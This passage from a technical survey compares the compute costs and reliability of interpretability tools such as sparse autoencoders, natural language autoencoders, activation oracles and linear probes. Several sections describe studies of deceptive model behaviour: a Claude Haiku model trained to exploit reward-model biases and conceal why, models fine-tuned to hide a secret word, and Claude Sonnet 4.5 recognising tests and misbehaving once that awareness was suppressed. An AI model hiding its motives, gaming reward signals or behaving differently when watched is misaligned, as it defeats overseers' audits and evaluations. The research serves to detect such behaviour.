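The cost per useful label can also be much higher than the cost per latent. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a measured cost of $28.76 for judging 141 latents from a model that predicts protein structures, or 20 cents each, with 40 requests to a language model per latent. Only 17 latents were interpretable, so each one cost $1.69 to find. Judging only latents that reappeared in independently trained autoencoders cut this to $0.33, but found only 9. For 141 latents, the extra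 training runs would probably cost more than the filter saves. Judging 30 million latents at 20 cents each would cost $6 million, so the filter could easily save more than the extra training costs, provided the developer can accept losing about half of the interpretable latents.

Many projects don't need a full set of labels. Someone studying a few prompts can label latents as they come up and save the labels for later.

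### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words, so it has no latents to label. It uses two language models, a verbalizer that writes the description and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from it. Both start as copies of the subject model. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the original's information.

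Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace one token's vector in the verbalizer's prompt with the activation. The verbalizer then generates a description as usual. The reconstructor has only the subject model's layers up to the one under study. It processes the description, and a learned linear map converts the last token's vector into a predicted activation.

Training began with a supervised stage, because an untrained verbalizer has never had a middle-layer activation in its prompt and produces nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 received passages cut off at random points and wrote summaries listing the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut-off point, while the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, explained variance was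 typically 0.3 to 0.4.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no summaries. For each activation h, the verbalizer generates several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one into a predicted activation ĥ. The verbalizer's reward is

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

As an invented example, suppose h = (0.6, 0.8), and one description leads to ĥ = (0.8, 0.6) while another leads to ĥ = (1, 0). The rewards are −0.08 and −0.8, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first. The reconstructor also learns to predict h more accurately from both. The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. A penalty for moving too far from the supervised version helps keep the text readable. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving.

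### The price of training and reading

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100s and raised explained variance from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 H100-hours for one layer, or $1,440 at $2.50 an hour. Training a 256K-latent sparse autoencoder for the same model on 8 billion tokens, at half of peak speed, would take about 320 H100-hours, three quarters of them spent running Gemma to collect the activations.

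The 576 hours do not include the supervised stage. Half a million summaries written by a frontier model at one cent each would cost $5,000, more than the reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explained variance grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount.

Separate NLAs for all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B would take about 36,000 H100-hours, slightly more than the whole Gemma Scope suite. But one NLA may work for several versions of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions, though they did not study this carefully. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide a secret word. They gave an NLA the difference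 between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, which revealed the word for most of the models.

Using an NLA costs far more than using a sparse autoencoder because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. For a transcript of 10,000 tokens,

10,000 activations × 500 tokens = 5 million generated tokens

5 million × 2 × 27 × 10⁹ FLOP ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

This is 500 times the computation that Gemma 3 27B needs to process the transcript itself. An H100 running at half its peak speed would take 9 minutes. Generating text usually runs much slower than that, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every new token. At 5% of peak speed, the job would take an hour and a half and cost about $4. The same job would cost $125 with a frontier model priced at $25 per million output tokens.

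Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Besides the time and money this takes, someone has to go through the resulting descriptions. Five million tokens of descriptions is about 3.6 million words, the length of roughly forty novels, so in practice another language model has to search or summarise them.

Researchers can reduce the compute needed by reading fewer activations. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was in a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response, which takes about 25,000 generated tokens per response. Sampling can miss things, however. In one test, Claude stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, probably because the statement took up only a small part of a long response. Shorter descriptions would also help. *Understanding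 Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a later evaluation of the released NLAs, limited descriptions to 150 tokens and still found them informative. At that length, describing the 10,000-token transcript takes at most 1.5 million generated tokens.

Researchers without their own chips can use two NLAs for free on Neuronpedia. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists a limit of 120 requests an hour per user, with up to 16 tokens per request. Reading the 10,000-token transcript at that rate would take more than five hours.

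### Did the extra cost help an auditor?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models (the systems that score a language model's answers during training). Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal why it did so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores.

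An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. It won if it found the common cause, which was that the model had learned about these biases and was exploiting them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

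The NLA and the sparse autoencoder both trained on general text that did not include the invented documents, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from those documents. A sparse autoencoder starts without this information. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the altered model.

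NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents, they often found the documents with a simple query, and the NLA didn't help. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. They mainly helped agents connect those habits to a cause.

The results depended heavily on the layer. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor who does not know the right layer may therefore have to train several NLAs. Choosing which tokens to read is easier, because the revealing descriptions came most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

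At a win rate of 12% to 15%, roughly six out of seven investigations still failed. In Anthropic's pre-release audits, researchers use NLAs mainly to generate hypotheses, which they then check by other methods.

### Can anyone trust the descriptions?

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a line of verse about a carrot and a rabbit, one description wrongly quoted the text as including "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Checking for recurrence costs more because it means running the NLA on more activations.

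Lek and colleagues checked the accuracy of descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. Even so, another language model that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

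In one example, the source text gave Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that someone's real name was about to appear, but listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, though two of the surnames resemble Grizzell, and such resemblances may help the reconstructor. Some claims may also count as unsupported because they describe what the subject model predicted would come next, which is not in the source text.

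More training may make the descriptions worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training on Claude models. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three smaller open models, reconstruction improved, but false claims and badly written sentences became more common. They also cite an experiment in which NLAs with different supervised starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy, but some gave much less plausible descriptions than others. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether extra training hours have improved the descriptions.

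Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a flaw in the method itself. A text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a supporting result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev found that descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

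The ordinary meaning of the words also appears to matter. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, so the two models were probably not communicating in a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited a description that suggested Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. Claude then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time. This shows that some of the description corresponded to something Claude was using, but not which of its other claims were true.

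Lek and colleagues reduced the number of false claims by changing the reward. The usual reward does not reflect some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description narrows this to right or left. Right and left average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the reward does not increase. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. The description now helps because it rules out up and down.

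For Gemma 3 12B, this lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, with about the same amount of useful information. The shares for the other two models fell to 72% and 73%. Even with the better reward, most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, so a user has to check important ones independently.

### Asking questions instead

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?", and the software adds one activation to the oracle's residual stream at each placeholder. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles to answer questions with known answers, such as questions about the instructions a model had received, and to predict the text just before or after the tokens that the activations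 came from. The prediction task needs no human labels, so any text can supply training examples.

Training used about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. It took 10 H100-hours for the Qwen3-8B oracle and 90 H200-hours for the Llama 3.3 70B oracle. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory. The 70B oracle took less than a sixth of the chip time of the NLA for Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model. Oracles take less compute to train because they learn from given answers, whereas NLA training generates several long descriptions for every activation and updates two language models. Karvonen and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original weights unchanged.

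*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a newer oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that receives activations from every layer and was trained on even less text, 22.6 million tokens. Training should take about 2 H100-hours by the 6 FLOP rule, at half of peak speed. The two oracles from Karvonen and colleagues took about six times as long as the rule predicts, so 12 H100-hours may be more realistic.

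The best oracles matched or beat the other interpretability methods on four tasks that tested models with hidden knowledge. In one, the subject models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, the oracle identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of the four tasks, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracles.

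Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA training prepares a model well to be an oracle. They fine-tuned verbalizers for Claude Opus 4.6 to answer questions and compared them with models that had first learned to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation. This simpler preparation often did about as well and took less computation, but with two or three million training examples it sometimes produced oracles that ignored the question and repeated the earlier text. More reinforcement learning did not consistently improve the NLA-based oracles, and some did best when fine-tuned straight after the supervised stage. Someone who only wants answers to specific questions therefore has little reason to train an NLA first.

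An NLA is more useful than an oracle when nobody knows what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and Russian appeared in the NLA descriptions long before the answer began. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. An investigator would probably not have asked an oracle whether the model represented the user as Russian. A "yes" would also have been weaker evidence, because the question would have suggested the answer.

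Oracles also fabricate details, and their answers are harder to check than NLA descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of the released Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too general to check. It also describes reducing false answers by asking several times and keeping only the answers that agree, which multiplies the compute by the number of attempts. Repetition won't help if an oracle consistently misses a particular concept, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports can happen with fine-tuned oracles.

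These tools may not add anything to what the transcript already shows. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether a language model can predict how changing the prompt would change a subject model's behaviour. The predictor can consult an oracle, an NLA or a labelled sparse autoencoder up to five times. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cites a finding that, for predictions of this kind, activation-based tools gave no insight beyond the model's written reasoning. When that reasoning is available and honest, reading it takes much less compute than using the tools. The tools are more likely to be worth the compute when a model leaves something out, as in the secret-word tests.

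### Paying per latent or per activation

For a single layer of Gemma 3 27B, the initial costs of the two approaches are similar. Training a 256K-latent autoencoder costs about $800, including collecting the activations, and labelling it with GPT-5 mini costs about $260. The NLA costs $1,440 plus the price of the summaries. Their costs diverge with use:

| Text read | Running the encoder | Running the NLA |
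|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | Less than a cent | $4 |
| 1 million tokens | Less than a cent | $380 |
| 1 billion tokens | $4 | $380,000 |

The encoder figures assume that the hardware runs at half of its peak speed, and the NLA figures assume 5%. The NLA's running cost is small compared with a researcher's salary for an audit of a few dozen transcripts, but prohibitive for monitoring a public service or a long training run.

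Labels save less work for whoever reads the results. With 50 active latents on a token and 30 tokens per label, the labels for one activation total 1,500 tokens, three times the length of an NLA description. The test in *Would this change your answer?* limits this by showing only the 15 strongest latents, at no more than 32 tokens per request.

The two tools can also work together. Lin and Chanin gave an NLA's verbalizer the directions of individual latents instead of activations, and the verbalizer produced passable labels for some of them without any example passages. They could not explain why this worked and had not tested it systematically. If the method proves reliable, the verbalizer could replace a frontier model for labelling, though at 500 tokens per label it would not necessarily be cheaper than a small model.

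A monitoring system could also use labelled latents to choose which activations an NLA reads. If the latents flagged one token in 10,000, reading the flagged activations from a billion tokens would cost about $38 instead of $380,000. But the autoencoder would need a latent for the relevant concept, and in the test with the altered Haiku model it had none for reward-model bias.

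## How far can the computation for training these tools be cut?

In theory, four published shortcuts could together reduce the compute needed to train a set of wide autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B by a factor of about 30. Researchers have tested these shortcuts separately, mostly on models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. The main one used on larger models is adapting existing autoencoders instead of training new ones.

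### Reusing a base model's autoencoders

A chat model is a base model with further training on conversations. If that training changes the activations only slightly, the base model's autoencoders should still work on the chat model. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this at a middle layer of Mistral 7B, using autoencoders with about 131,000 latents. On the chat model, the base model's autoencoder explained 61% of the variance in activations, compared with 69% for one trained on the chat model.

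These scores exclude fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks, which have unusually large activations. Including them lowered the first score to 0.32. Kissane and colleagues fixed the problem by training the base model's autoencoder on the chat model's activations for 5 million more tokens. Its explained variance rose to 0.65, with slightly fewer active latents per token than the autoencoder trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. The developer therefore needs 1/160 as much text for the second model, but explained variance is about 0.04 lower.

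DeepMind adapted its Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders to chat models with up to 27 billion parameters by training them further, but McDougall and colleagues don't say how much compute this saved. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents that OpenAI trained on the base version of GPT-4o and then used on later versions without further training. Many of the old labels should still apply, so reuse can also save on labelling, which may cost more than training.

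The method doesn't always work. Autoencoders for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model failed on its chat version, whose weights had changed by an unusually large amount. The last layer can also be a problem, as He et al. found with Llama-3.1-8B and *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports for Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

### How long does an autoencoder stay valid?

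Developers often train a chat model further with reinforcement learning on maths or programming problems. This seems to leave an autoencoder's most active latents largely in place. *SAEPO* (2026) reports that 94.3% to 97.1% of the 1,000 latents most often active in Qwen3-1.7B were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. The autoencoder had trained only on ordinary web text.

In a harsher test, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds, each time on text that the previous version had written. A control model trained on the same amount of real text. By the end, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. The original autoencoders became steadily worse at reconstructing Pythia's activations. In Gemma, the damage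 was greatest at a late layer.

Further training of the autoencoders largely restored the quality of the copies. On Pythia, however, it didn't restore the usefulness of individual latents. A classifier using all the latents could again detect chosen properties of a text, but one limited to the best one, two or five latents still did worse than on the control.

Different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations, even if their latents respond to different things. Suppose one latent has direction u and responds to French, and another has direction v, at right angles to u, and responds to recipes. A new dictionary could use the directions (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 instead. Combinations of these two can produce everything that u and v could, but detecting French now requires both latents. Gupte and colleagues give this argument for a simplified, linear autoencoder. It shows that a new dictionary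 can split a concept across latents, not that it must, and the results for Gemma varied by layer and by test.

Ordinary chat training is much milder than five rounds of this. But Kissane and colleagues judged their adapted autoencoder by how accurately it copied the model's activations and how those copies affected the model's predictions. Neither measure would reveal this kind of damage, so a developer who adapts an old autoencoder should also test individual latents.

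### Sharing between layers and between models

Each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so activations from neighbouring layers are often similar. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) used this similarity in *Group-SAE* to train fewer autoencoders. They measured the average angle between the activations of each pair of layers and grouped the most similar layers. They trained one autoencoder per group on a random mixture of activations from all the layers in that group. The last layer behaved differently, so it kept its own autoencoder.

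If collecting the activations takes A FLOP and training one autoencoder takes T, the cost for L layers in G groups falls from

A + L × T to A + G × T

Sharing autoencoders between layers cut training compute by 42.5% for a model with 160 million parameters and by 53.7% for one with a billion, the largest tested. Unexplained variance rose by about 0.015. Training a narrower autoencoder for every layer with the same compute gave worse results. On the largest model, replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 8.1% with the narrower autoencoders and 6.4% with the shared ones.

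Sharing also roughly halves the number of latents to label. But Ghilardi and colleagues tested it only on the residual stream. Attention and MLP outputs may differ more from one layer to the next because, unlike the residual stream, they don't accumulate across layers.

Autoencoders can also be transferred between models of different sizes. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a linear map between the residual streams of a small and a larger model from the same family, and used it to convert the small model's autoencoder into one for the larger model. Without further training, the converted autoencoder performs poorly. In the transfer from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the unexplained variance rose from 0.21 to 0.42. One cause is that the converted directions span only as many dimensions as the small model's residual stream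 has.

The converted autoencoder works better as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, training from it reached an explained variance of about 0.9 with 30% to 50% fewer FLOP than training from scratch. That figure includes the compute for the map but not for collecting activations. The saving also depends on the small model's autoencoder already existing. Training one for Pythia-70M would take two thirds as much compute as training one of the same width for Pythia-160M, which would cancel the saving. The method therefore makes sense for autoencoder suites that would cover several sizes of one model family anyway.

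### Using only part of the dictionary for each token

An ordinary autoencoder checks every latent on every token. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the latents among several smaller autoencoders, called experts. A small network, the router, reads each activation and sends it to one expert. With N experts and M latents in total,

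training compute per token = 6 × (dN + 2dM/N)

The dN term is the router's compute, which is usually negligible. Using eight experts would reduce the compute for a 131K-latent autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B from 5.6 billion to 0.7 billion FLOP per token.

On GPT-2 small, with 32 active latents per token, Switch autoencoders often reached the same reconstruction error as an ordinary autoencoder with about a tenth of the compute. They needed more latents, because each expert can use only its own. If a concept occurs alongside many others, several experts have to learn it separately. In the Switch autoencoders, 5% to 10% of the latents had a near-duplicate, compared with none in the ordinary ones. The extra latents take up memory and may need labels, and labelling them would offset part of the saving.

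At the same width, quality falls slightly on the residual stream and more elsewhere. With eight experts, explained variance fell from 0.961 to 0.955 on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the largest model tested. On the MLP output of a middle layer of GPT-2, it fell from 0.782 to 0.733. Routing can also reduce running time, as it did in the 26-minute training run on GPT-2 small.

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) attributes the limits of this design to duplicated latents. It describes a successor that sends each activation to two or more experts and keeps the strongest latents across those experts. Two experts take twice as much compute per token as one, so the successor gives up some of the saving to make better use of the latents.

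### Giving each latent fewer connections

In an ordinary autoencoder, each latent has a learned number for every dimension of the activation. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, connected each latent to only a few randomly chosen dimensions, and these connections stay fixed during training. The encoder uses the same connections and numbers as the decoder. Choosing the dimensions randomly helps keep latents distinguishable, since any small group of latents will usually connect to many different dimensions.

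On Qwen2.5-3B, the largest model in the study, each latent had 7 connections instead of 2,048, or 293 times fewer. To measure the loss of quality, Mendoza-Smith replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's copies and tested how well the model still predicted text. The sparsely connected autoencoder preserved 84% as much of this ability as an ordinary one did, and adding connections made the copies better.

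The decoder has 293 times fewer parameters, but training time may fall by much less. Memory speed limits programs that skip the missing connections, just as it limits sparse kernels. The design looks most useful where memory is the main obstacle, as with cross-layer transcoders, but the experiments tested only single-layer autoencoders.

### Training on the model's predictions

Standard training minimizes the error in the copy of the activation, but researchers often care more about whether the subject model makes the same predictions when the copy replaces the original. End-to-end training therefore runs the subject model once with the original activation and once with the copy, and adds the difference between the two sets of predictions to the loss.

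End-to-end training takes much more compute. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that each step takes four times as much compute as running the model once. The run also has to continue to the last layer, which doubles the compute for an autoencoder at a middle layer, and autoencoders can't share one set of activations. For six autoencoders on one middle layer, the total is up to 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 times the usual compute for running the subject model. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reports that training in three settings took 2.1, 4.8 and 8.2 hours with the standard method, and 8.4, 24.8 and 50 hours end to end.

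Karvonen calculates that full end-to-end training of the roughly 1,260 Gemma Scope autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B would have taken about 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than Google used to pretrain the model.

Karvonen instead uses standard training for most of the run and switches to the end-to-end loss for the last 25 million tokens. Compared with standard training alone, this reduced the damage to the model's predictions by 20% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, the largest model he tried, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token, but did worse with 20. For a wide autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B, the extra step would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 4% of the compute for training the autoencoder.

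Better predictions did not consistently make the latents more useful. SAEBench scores rose on some tests and fell on others, depending on the type of autoencoder. The short final stage is most promising for circuit tracing, where errors in the copies can hide part of a computation. McDougall and colleagues used this stage on a few of the Gemma Scope 2 tools.

### Which savings multiply?

Savings from different methods multiply fully only when the methods reduce the same part of the compute in different ways. Layer grouping reduces the number of autoencoders to train, and routing reduces the compute needed to train each one. Neither reduces the compute for collecting activations, which therefore becomes a larger share of the total.

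Suppose a developer wants 131K-latent autoencoders for the residual stream at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and its chat version, trained on 8 billion tokens each. The table applies four changes in turn, ending with replay. Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Change | Training | Collecting activations | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,788 | 294 | 4,082 | |
| Adapt the base autoencoders to the chat model, with 160 times less text | 1,906 | 148 | 2,054 | 2.0× |
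| Share one autoencoder between two layers | 953 | 148 | 1,101 | 1.9× |
| Divide each autoencoder into eight experts | 119 | 148 | 267 | 4.1× |
| Replay a buffer of 320 million tokens | 119 | 7 | 126 | 2.1× |

Together, the savings cut the total by a factor of 32, far less than the 800 obtained by multiplying them (2 × 2 × 8 × 25). At half of peak speed, the total drops from about 2,300 H100-hours to 71, or from $5,700 to $180 at $2.50 an hour. Steps that used to be negligible now matter. For example, a short end-to-end stage for the 21 base autoencoders would add about 39 units, nearly a third of the new total.

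The quality losses accumulate too. If they add up, grouping, routing and replay would together reduce explained variance by roughly 0.03 on the base model, and the chat model would lose another 0.04. The losses could also interact. For example, an autoencoder shared between layers must represent more varied activations, so dividing it into experts might do more harm than usual.

Other savings overlap. To correct autoencoders, Karvonen tried fine-tuning them, adapting the subject model around them and adding a small linear correction. Each helped, but combining them gave little further benefit, probably because they all fixed the same error. Starting an autoencoder from the weights of a neighbouring layer's autoencoder should also save less once the two layers share an autoencoder. Sparse kernels do combine with routing, at least in the FLOP count, because routing reduces the computation in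 the encoder's forward pass, which the kernels don't change.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Researchers have measured the saving from adapting a base model's autoencoder at 7 billion parameters, but they have measured savings from grouping, routing, sparse connections and short end-to-end training only at 3 billion or below. Recent suites still use conventional designs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a 2026 suite for Qwen3 chat models with up to 8 billion parameters, which has an ordinary autoencoder for each layer and site, and calls comprehensive suites "still highly resource-intensive".

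### Spending more for a consistent dictionary

Some researchers are using more computation instead of less, because autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries if their random starting values differ. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that only 20% of the directions in one dictionary could be matched by a single direction in another. Translating an attribution graph latent by latent reproduced 0.22 of it by the paper's measure, and allowing each latent to correspond to a combination of several raised this to 0.57. If two runs produce such different directions, it is unclear which run, if either, describes the subject model.

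In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the encoder, which must choose the active latents in a single pass. Their method, ConSDL, removes the encoder. For each activation, it starts with a rough set of latent strengths and refines them over many steps, each time comparing the reconstructed activation with the original. It updates the dictionary only after these steps.

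In a test on artificial data with a known dictionary, an ordinary autoencoder recovered the dictionary well when it had about 3,000 entries but almost completely failed at 12,000. ConSDL recovered it nearly perfectly at both sizes. On two language models and two vision models, separate runs of ConSDL agreed more closely than those of six types of autoencoder. Agreement was 17.6% higher than the autoencoders' average for the dictionaries and 35.9% higher for the latent strengths.

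One improvement step takes about 4dM FLOP because it multiplies by the dictionary twice, while a complete training step for an ordinary autoencoder takes 12dM. A hundred improvement steps per activation would therefore take over 30 times as much compute as ordinary training. They would also make the tool slower to use, because each new activation needs the same steps.

The sparse-to-sparse method takes less compute, about 1.5 times that of standard training, but is designed for consistency between layers instead of between runs. It trains each layer's latents to predict those of the next layer. A baseline that treats the residual stream as unchanged between layers explained 0.32 of the variation in the next layer's latents, compared with 0.59 for the sparse-to-sparse method.

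Reusing an existing autoencoder saves compute and keeps dictionaries comparable. If a chat model's autoencoder is initialized from the base model's, the two will share many latents, so researchers can compare the models directly. But if some of the first autoencoder's latents are products of its random initialization, every autoencoder adapted from it will inherit them.

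## What can be learned without training a sparse autoencoder?

If researchers can name a property and supply examples of it, a linear probe usually detects it at least as well as a sparse autoencoder, for less than a thousandth of the compute. Finding properties that nobody thought to look for is harder, but Goodfire argued in autumn 2026 that researchers can do it by examining the neurons of the model they are studying. Other groups train models to be interpretable, which increases training compute by anything from a few per cent to a factor of a thousand.

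### What a linear probe costs

A linear probe takes an activation x and calculates

score = w · x + b

where w is a learned list of numbers as long as the activation and b is a learned offset. A high score means that the property is probably present. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe has 3,585 parameters, compared with 940 million for an autoencoder with 131,072 latents.

Suppose a developer has 4,046 labelled prompts, averaging 200 tokens each, and trains the probe on one activation per prompt for 1,000 passes over the data. Then

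running Gemma: 4,046 × 200 × 2 × 9.2 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

training the probe: 6 × 3,584 × 4,046 × 1,000 ≈ 8.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Training the probe takes less compute than running Gemma on five tokens. The whole job, including collecting the activations, takes about 30 seconds on one H100 at half of peak speed and costs 2 cents. The activations take up 58 megabytes. Collecting activations for a wide autoencoder and training it takes about 13,000 times as much compute as the whole probe job.

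Running the probe adds 7,168 FLOP to the 18.4 billion that Gemma needs for each token. A wide autoencoder's encoder is in effect a set of 131,072 probes for properties that nobody chose, and running it adds about 5% to Gemma's compute.

Labeling examples to train a probe can cost much more than the compute. Examples with and without the property being probed for should not differ in any other systematic way, or the probe may learn the wrong difference. A successful probe shows only that an activation contains some information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the model may not be using it.

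### Google DeepMind's comparison

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders would help detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some were disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals), and others contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as counting the words. The 3,850 test prompts came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks.

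The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than a probe that uses the whole activation.

The linear probe instead outperformed the classifiers built on autoencoder latents. Its AUROC was 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

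Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's copies of the activations lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the copies instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The rest of the problem is harder to explain, but harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn it.

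The autoencoders did help to prepare the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts included questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the autoencoder too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can also find such accidental patterns. Because such flaws are in the data, a ready-made autoencoder for a small model can help to find them even if the probe is for a much larger model.

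Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after this and several other disappointing results. They also suggested that if autoencoders are only a rough practical aid, lower-quality ones that take less compute might be the better choice.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's team announced a broader change of strategy around the start of December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It recommends choosing a concrete safety problem, measuring progress on a task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. It recommends complex tools only when the simple ones fail.

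The main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. The researchers calculated a steering vector, the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, and subtracted it from the activations during the tests. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Directions from sparse autoencoders did not work better than this vector. For a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, running the two prompts needed for such a vector, at 100 tokens each, takes an H100 less than a hundredth of a second.

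Nanda (2025) presented Google DeepMind's new approach to interpretability in a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When researchers already know what they are looking for, Google DeepMind recommends building a dataset instead of using an autoencoder. It still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering unexpected things, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it knows about, and it released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

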